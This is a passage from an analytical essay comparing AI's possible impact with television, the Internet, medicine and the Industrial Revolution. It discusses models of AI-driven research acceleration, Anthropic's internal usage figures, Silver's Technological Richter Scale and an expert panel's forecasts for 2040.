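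The historical objection that no earlier technology raised growth above 3 percent is less convincing against this argument than against ordinary claims about AI. Earlier machines couldn't design better machines, and they all needed people to work alongside them. The objections about bottlenecks are stronger, because assuming in a growth model that machines replace all labour doesn't show that they will.

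The loop could start with software alone. Hardware improves slowly because factories take years to build, but a company can use a better program immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, argues that AI progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

The time between generations of AI also matters. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, progress can't become infinite in a finite time if each generation takes a fixed time to produce, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. It can if generations get shorter quickly enough, even when each adds the same amount. If the first takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. In reality, generation times couldn't keep shrinking like that, and training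 a leading model can currently take three months or more, but progress can be extremely fast without becoming infinite.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Some observers see researchers' use of AI as the start of this loop. Others, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes, think it is more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which also helped people write software. The two sides could agree about what AI does in laboratories today and still disagree about whether it will make progress accelerate.

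Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the strength of the loop. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

*return to research effort × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1*

They set the return to research at 1 because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of three a year, while the number of researchers and the amount of computing for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measured the effect of algorithms with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points.

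They found almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each additional point on the index would have to make research 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual productivity gain per point. In early 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain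 acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. Staff reported the fourfold gain for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for another, Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely too high. The threshold could also be too high. It depends on the return to research, for which Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. At 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8 percent a point, which is below the estimate of 9 percent. But if staff were three times as productive instead of four, the estimate would fall to 7 percent, below the threshold again. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

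Anthropic has published more detailed figures on its own use of AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI performs, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the ratings are not independent.

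AI can do a large share of the work without greatly increasing its speed. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, even though its engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Bottlenecks could explain the difference. Suppose that people's work and computing each make up half of research, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If AI makes people four times as productive and computing stays the same, research becomes only 1.6 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be worth little, as Demirer and colleagues' study of software releases suggested.

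METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's claims with access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly support more than one interpretation.

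The most prominent warning about the loop is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies currently employ.

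Using Ho and Whitfill's returns to research, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that the returns stay high and that nothing else gets in the way, and they list several things that might:

- Experiments may need more computing as models grow. If they need proportionally more, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion.
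- The supply of text from the Internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and coding, but biology may still require slow laboratory work.
- Some research tasks may remain hard to automate, and nobody yet knows which.
- Training runs take months, though developers can also improve a model after its main training.

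Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point. Several authors work for companies that are trying to automate research, which gives them unusually good information but also an interest in people believing that their products are powerful. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

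Even an intelligence explosion might not match the Industrial Revolution. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI could quickly get better at writing faster training code without getting much better at running a building site. Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman systems might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. A sudden rise in AI's test scores would therefore be weak evidence that economic growth would soon follow.

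### Replacing human labour

Ben Garfinkel doubted that much could be concluded from the early growth data, but he is more willing to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he distinguishes the many general purpose technologies from a much smaller class that he calls revolutionary. He argues that AI would be revolutionary if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains.

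Earlier inventions took over particular kinds of work and left people to do the rest. A tractor did the work of many farmhands, but it needed a driver, and the other farmhands could find jobs in factories. If machines could do nearly everything, an economy could grow without more workers, and most people could no longer count on earning a living by working. Governments would also depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Even if growth stayed at 2 percent, these changes could make AI comparable to the Industrial Revolution by a different measure. But Garfinkel's argument is conditional and is little help in predicting whether or when AI will reach that point.

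Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the Internet, so "normal" allows for large effects. They distinguish three stages: progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is the slowest, because companies have to reorganise, retrain workers and satisfy regulators.

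One example is a program meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate during development but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes detected only what the doctor already knew. Faster computers would not have revealed this, because somebody had to try the program on real patients.

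AI companies are the main exception. They write their own rules, employ people who want to use the technology and can test much of the output automatically, which helps explain why Claude's share of leading work at Anthropic rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. Few hospitals or building firms could change that quickly. But local politics can slow AI companies too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them.

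Slow adoption limits the speed of the change more than its eventual size. Suppose AI eventually quadruples output, as in the example where half of all tasks become free and the workers move to the other half. If this takes 20 years, it adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth. If it takes 70 years, it adds 2 points, about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and if it takes 140 years, it adds only 1. In each case growth then returns to its old rate, unless AI has also made it permanently easier to produce new ideas. AI could therefore match the Industrial Revolution even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace. The Industrial Revolution itself added very little to British incomes in its first sixty years.

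## Can all of these be placed on one scale, and where do experts put AI?

The ranking of television, the Internet, modern medicine and the Industrial Revolution depends on whether one counts hours, money, years of life or growth. The table gives the most usable figure for each.

| | Hours of the day | Value in money | Years of life | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 2.6 hours, or 17 percent of waking time | Less than the Internet | No estimate | Very little |
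| Internet | No comparable total | At least 2 percent of income, about eleven years in | No estimate | Part of information technology's 1.86 points a year, 1996–2000 |
| Modern medicine | No estimate | More than $1.2 million per American, if it gets all the credit for longer lives since 1900 | Up to 32 years for Americans since 1900 | No estimate |
| Industrial Revolution | No estimate | About nine-tenths of today's income | Up to 36 years worldwide by 2000, including medicine | From under 0.1 percent a year to about 2 percent |

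Television ranks first by hours and last by money. Medicine and the Industrial Revolution are surprisingly close by money. At 3.5 percent interest, $1.2 million would pay $42,000 a year, about equal to American GDP per person in 2004. The Industrial Revolution is far ahead of the others on growth.

The figures for years of life overlap almost completely, since both cover the same long fall in death rates. The empty cells mean only that nobody has a usable estimate. For example, television may have shortened some people's lives by making them less active, but the studies of its arrival looked at voting, schooling and births.

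### One unit for income and years of life

Combining the columns requires an exchange rate between years, hours and dollars. The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed one in *Beyond GDP?* (2016) to compare living standards between countries. They imagine someone about to live as a random person in another country, without knowing how rich she will be or how long she will live. The country's consumption-equivalent welfare is the fraction of American consumption that would make life in the United States equally attractive to her. France had about 67 percent of American income per person but 92 percent of American welfare, because French people lived longer, worked less and had more equal incomes.

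In simplified form, the calculation is

*welfare = years of life × (value of being alive + log of consumption + value of leisure − penalty for inequality)*

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, whether a person starts rich or poor. To apply this to medicine, we can set today's consumption at 1, so that its logarithm is zero, and ignore leisure and inequality. If a year of life is worth 5 units, or about five years of consumption, then someone who lives 79 years has 395 units, and someone who lives 47 years, the American average in 1900, has 235.

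Cutting the longer-lived person's consumption by 87 percent would also leave her with 235 units. The extra 32 years are therefore worth as much as a 7.6-fold rise in consumption, which is less than the roughly tenfold rise in world income since 1800. If medicine accounts for only half of those years, its share is worth a 2.8-fold rise. Medicine comes close to the Industrial Revolution only if we credit it with nearly all the years, including those that came from cleaner water and better food.

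This unit works well for measuring changes in income and health, but it gives almost no weight to television or the Internet. It counts leisure hours but not what people do with them, and it misses free services much as GDP does. Jones and Klenow also leave out illness that doesn't kill, the natural environment and political freedom. Nuclear weapons have hardly affected their measure since 1945, even though they changed relations between states.

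### Three levels of transformation

Another approach is to sort changes into levels without converting them into a common unit. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define three levels for AI, all of which require practically irreversible change. Narrowly transformative AI would change one area, such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, would change most important areas of life, as electricity did, and would probably raise productivity throughout the economy. Radically transformative AI would also alter long-run measures of human well-being or reverse trends that had seemed permanent. Their historical examples of this highest level are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

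The names are confusing because Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI matches their highest level, not their middle one. Two people could agree that AI will be transformative while one is thinking of electricity and the other of the Industrial Revolution. Like Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages, the levels describe a technology's potential effects rather than the effects it has already had.

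The Internet fits the middle level, at least when counted together with the computer. Medicine is harder to place. It helped to more than double world life expectancy, which is extreme enough for the highest level, but that level also requires a change to most areas of life. Longer lives arguably changed families, work and pensions too. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mostly set aside changes that are extreme but narrow, because breadth and extremity often go together.

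They leave open whether a technology has to pass through the lower levels first. Steam power began with a few uses and later contributed to a much larger change, while nuclear weapons did not lead to broader change, at least not directly. If AI could reach the highest level without first producing smaller transformations, a modest effect so far would be little reassurance.

### Silver's Technological Richter Scale

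The statistician Nate Silver, best known for his election forecasts, proposed a finer scale in *On the Edge* (2024). He named it after the Richter scale for earthquakes. The levels and examples below come from the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

| Level | What qualifies | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
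| 2 | An idea that someone uses but never spreads | A family's better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A sale of the product or of the rights to it |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, a leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
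| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Automobiles, electricity, the Internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, likes the scale but disputes several placements. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in Level 7 and the microwave oven in Level 6. In a poll, Mowshowitz's readers rated the blockchain below a range of Level 6 inventions, and he moved it down to a low 6 at best. He also cites an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwaves had saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, and compares it with the total market value of all cryptocurrencies,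 about $2 trillion. That comparison is weaker evidence than the poll, because it sets a benefit to users against the price of an asset and because the $4.5 trillion figure came from a chatbot.

He thinks Silver underrates credit cards, and that they could plausibly be an 8 if debit cards count too. His readers preferred electricity to the Internet and the automobile by a wide margin, although Silver puts all three at the same level. Each level spans a factor of ten, so an 8.0 and an 8.9 can differ greatly.

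Silver's placement of nuclear weapons is a bigger problem. He admits that they have little obvious effect on daily life in a country protected by its own weapons, but he puts them in Level 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. He is ranking them by what might have happened, weighted by its probability, although he ranks credit cards by what they actually did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone look at how many areas of life changed, and they put nuclear weapons in their lowest level.

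### Television and medicine on the scale

Television probably belongs near the top of Level 7. It must rank above the VCR, which is useless without a television. If Facebook is typical, television also takes up more of the day than social media, which is a high 7. People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. But television's measured effects on voting, schooling and births were modest. If it also transformed national politics, an effect that comparisons between towns cannot detect, that would be a reason to move it up to Level 8.

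Medicine could be an 8 or a 9. Vaccines alone prevented about 154 million deaths in fifty years, so it would be odd to rank medicine below the automobile. If medicine includes public health, its value, measured in consumption, approaches that of the Industrial Revolution, which suggests Level 9. A single family of drugs would rank much lower. Sulfa drugs, for example, added less than a year to American life expectancy. Because the scale is logarithmic, halving medicine's impact would lower it by only 0.3 of a level, so disputes over how much credit it deserves matter less.

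### Ten times larger and ten times rarer

Silver borrows two rules from earthquakes. Inventions at each level are ten times as powerful as those at the level below, and ten times as rare. Together, the rules imply that the inventions at each level have the same total effect on history.

Suppose a thousand years produce one Level 9 invention with an impact of 1,000 units. They should also produce ten Level 8 inventions worth 100 units each, a hundred Level 7 inventions worth 10 each and a thousand Level 6 inventions worth 1 each. Each group adds up to 1,000 units, so ordinary improvements would matter as much in total as the wheel or the printing press. That could be true, and it fits Fogel's conclusion that no single innovation was vital to growth in the nineteenth century. But the pattern fails at the bottom of the scale. The same thousand years should produce a hundred million Level 1 thoughts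 in the shower, and thoughts that nobody acts on have no impact, however many there are.

The rule of ten depends on what one measures, even for earthquakes. One step up the Richter scale means ten times as much ground movement but about 32 times as much energy. Earthquakes become only about ten times rarer with each step, so the largest ones release most of the energy. If inventions followed that pattern, a few great ones would account for most of history, so the choice between 10 and 32 matters a great deal. Silver takes his figure from earthquakes, not from data about inventions.

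His own examples do not fit the rule very well. With Post-it notes at 6.0 and the printing press at 9.0 or higher, the printing press should be at least a thousand times as important. If the Industrial Revolution is a 9.0, it was only about 126 times as important as the VCR, at 6.9. The income figures also suggest a wider gap between the Internet and the Industrial Revolution. The Industrial Revolution's nine-tenths of income is 45 times the Internet's 2 percent, so if the Internet is an 8.0, the Industrial Revolution should be nearly a 9.7.

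The frequencies look wrong as well. Electric power, the automobile and the Internet all came into use within about 120 years, though inventions of that size are supposed to appear about once a century. Perhaps major inventions have become more common as the world has become richer and more populous. The scale is still useful for ranking inventions roughly, but nobody has shown that its steps are equal.

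### A panel's forecast for 2040

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, used Silver's scale to ask 339 experts how large AI's impact would be. They recruited computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and policy researchers, and weighted the answers so that each group counted for a quarter. They also asked members of the public and superforecasters (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics).

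Each person divided 100 percent among Levels 5 to 10 to rate AI's "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040 against that of past technologies. The short level descriptions gave electricity and automobiles as examples of Level 8. Level 9 included the Industrial Revolution, which is not among the examples in Silver's passage. The word "net" leaves it unclear whether large harms should cancel large benefits.

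In 2025 the experts gave Level 9 or above an average chance of 32 percent, and the public gave it 22 percent. For Level 8 or above, the averages were 63 percent among experts and 43 percent among the public.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's new answers, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Experts now gave 35 percent to Level 8, 24 percent to Level 9 and 11 percent to Level 10, leaving 30 percent for Levels 5 to 7. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 34, 23 and 8.5 percent for the top three levels.

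Survey results can change partly because different people answer, so the better comparison uses the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among these experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. If the steps are really tenfold, the experts' increase of 0.2 corresponds to about 58 percent more impact. But while 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a level, 11 percent lowered it by that much.

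The share of these experts who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. So the typical expert expects a change about as big as electricity. But averages don't show how much experts disagree about the extremes. An average of 11 percent for Level 10 could mean that every expert gives it about an 11 percent chance, or that one in nine is certain of it and the rest rule it out.

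Mowshowitz would question the 24 percent for Level 9. He finds it hard to imagine AI stopping there, because a system that changed history as much as agriculture did could probably help build something smarter than people, which would be a Level 10. When GPT-4 was the standard, he already considered Level 8 certain and expected the improvements he was confident of to bring AI to about 8.5. When he asked his followers about the next generation of models, only 45 percent agreed that it would be at least as big as the Internet.

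Silver's own forecast is harder to compare because it has no fixed date. In ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he gives a 25 percent chance that AI transforms the world fairly soon and another 25 percent that it does so over the next few decades. In the remaining 50 percent, AI is more important than the Internet or the automobile but does not fundamentally change how people deal with one another. The Internet and the automobile are two of his examples of Level 8, so even his least dramatic outcome ranks above some Level 8 technologies. The panel's experts, by contrast, gave a 30 percent chance to a smaller impact by 2040.

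The deadline can explain a difference like this. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues that AI could reach 10.0 within fifty years, once it adapts to new work faster than people can retrain. But it describes enormous change in the next few years as unrealistic. Someone who agrees could still put AI at Level 8 in 2040.

### How much depends on Level 10

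The average level and the average impact are very different things on a logarithmic scale. The table uses the experts' answers from 2026, puts the whole remaining 30 percent at Level 7 and counts the impact of a Level 8 technology as 1. (The panel's organisers did not publish this calculation.)

| Level | Probability | Impact | Probability × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 percent | 0.1 | 0.03 |
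| 8 | 35 percent | 1 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 24 percent | 10 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11 percent | 100 | 11 |
| Total | 100 percent | | 13.78 |

AI's expected impact is almost 14 times that of a Level 8 technology, which corresponds to about Level 9.1. Four-fifths of it comes from the 11 percent chance of Level 10. The experts think AI's impact is most likely to be comparable to electricity's, but the expected impact from their forecasts is slightly above the level the panel gave the Industrial Revolution.

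Putting some of the remaining 30 percent at Levels 5 and 6, where some of it certainly belongs, barely changes the result. The result depends much more on how far apart the levels are. If each level were only three times as large as the one below, expected impact would fall to about Level 8.7, and Level 10 would account for less than half of it. Because the estimate depends so heavily on an untested rule, it is a poor guide to how large AI's effects will be. It does show why two people can agree that Level 8 is the most likely outcome and still disagree completely about how much AI matters.

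Level 10 includes both a world that AI has made vastly richer and one in which it has displaced humanity, so a large expected impact does not mean that people should expect to benefit. Silver gave roughly even odds of a good or bad result at that level, and Mowshowitz thinks the odds are worse.

### Could anyone score this forecast?

Murphy and colleagues told participants that the team would never settle the question, because the answer is "inherently subjective". They offered prizes for the most thoughtful explanations instead. Alternatively, a new panel could place AI on the scale in 2041, and the old forecasts could be scored against its answer. But the panel might be used to AI by then and underrate it, as people do with running water.

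The same survey shows another difficulty with using a panel as the judge. Respondents estimated what percentage of panellists would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The first version of the paper reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23 percent, as the chance that it would best describe the world. These quantities are different, because someone who is sure that 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario should also be sure that another scenario will get more votes.

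Even a perfect judge could not tell good forecasters from bad ones on the most important part of the forecast, the probability of Level 10. The Brier score, a standard method, squares the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If AI does not reach Level 10, a forecaster who gave it 11 percent receives a penalty of 0.0121, and one who gave it 1 percent receives 0.0001. Luck on a few other questions would easily outweigh that difference. Yet moving those 10 percentage points from Level 10 to Level 8 would cut the expected impact in the table from 13.8 to 3.9.

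Forecasts of measurable outcomes are easier to score. For instance, the panel's median expert predicted in 2025 that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030. Researchers can check that figure with a survey, but the survey will not show whether AI was as important as electricity.

### Rankings made in advance

The best-known early ranking of the Internet was far too low. In a column for the technology magazine *The Red Herring*, Krugman (1998) predicted that the Internet's growth would slow drastically and that by 2005 its effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's". He was responding to Metcalfe's law, by which the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. Doubling a network from ten people to twenty, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Krugman argued that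 most of those connections were worthless because "most people have nothing to say to each other".

Krugman was wrong about the Internet's growth, and has said so. He told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that he could not remember writing the column. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* defends his prediction about the economy but not the one about the Internet's growth. The defense has some merit, since American productivity growth was slow for more than a decade after 2007. But productivity grew quickly in the years right after his column, and Econlib (2014) quotes him admitting he was wrong to doubt a productivity boom.

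People can still argue about the remark because he never said what he was measuring. He was clearly wrong if he meant value to users, since it is hard to believe that fax machines were ever worth 2 percent of income to their users. Whether he was wrong about productivity is less certain, because economists have no separate figure for the Internet's contribution and nobody seems to have measured the fax machine's.

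Krugman's early critics used company value, which turned out to be no better a measure. In an email exchange in May 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was probably worth more than the world's fax machine industry. Hanson (2000) replied that Krugman was allowing himself some hyperbole. Bostrom was right about the Internet, but a share price reflects the profits investors expect. Cisco's shares lost most of their value over the next two years, while Internet use kept growing.

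Other early rankings were far too high. In 2001 the investor John Doerr reportedly suggested that the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, might be bigger than the Internet. Its maker ended production in 2020 after disappointing sales. These two examples are weak evidence of how often such rankings fail, because people remember the embarrassing ones. Estimating the failure rate would require a list of predictions recorded before anyone knew the results.

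The panel is building such a list for nearer events. In spring 2026 its median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models. The experts probably expected too little progress on that test, but this does not mean they underestimated AI's effect on society. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they differ on how quickly AI will improve.
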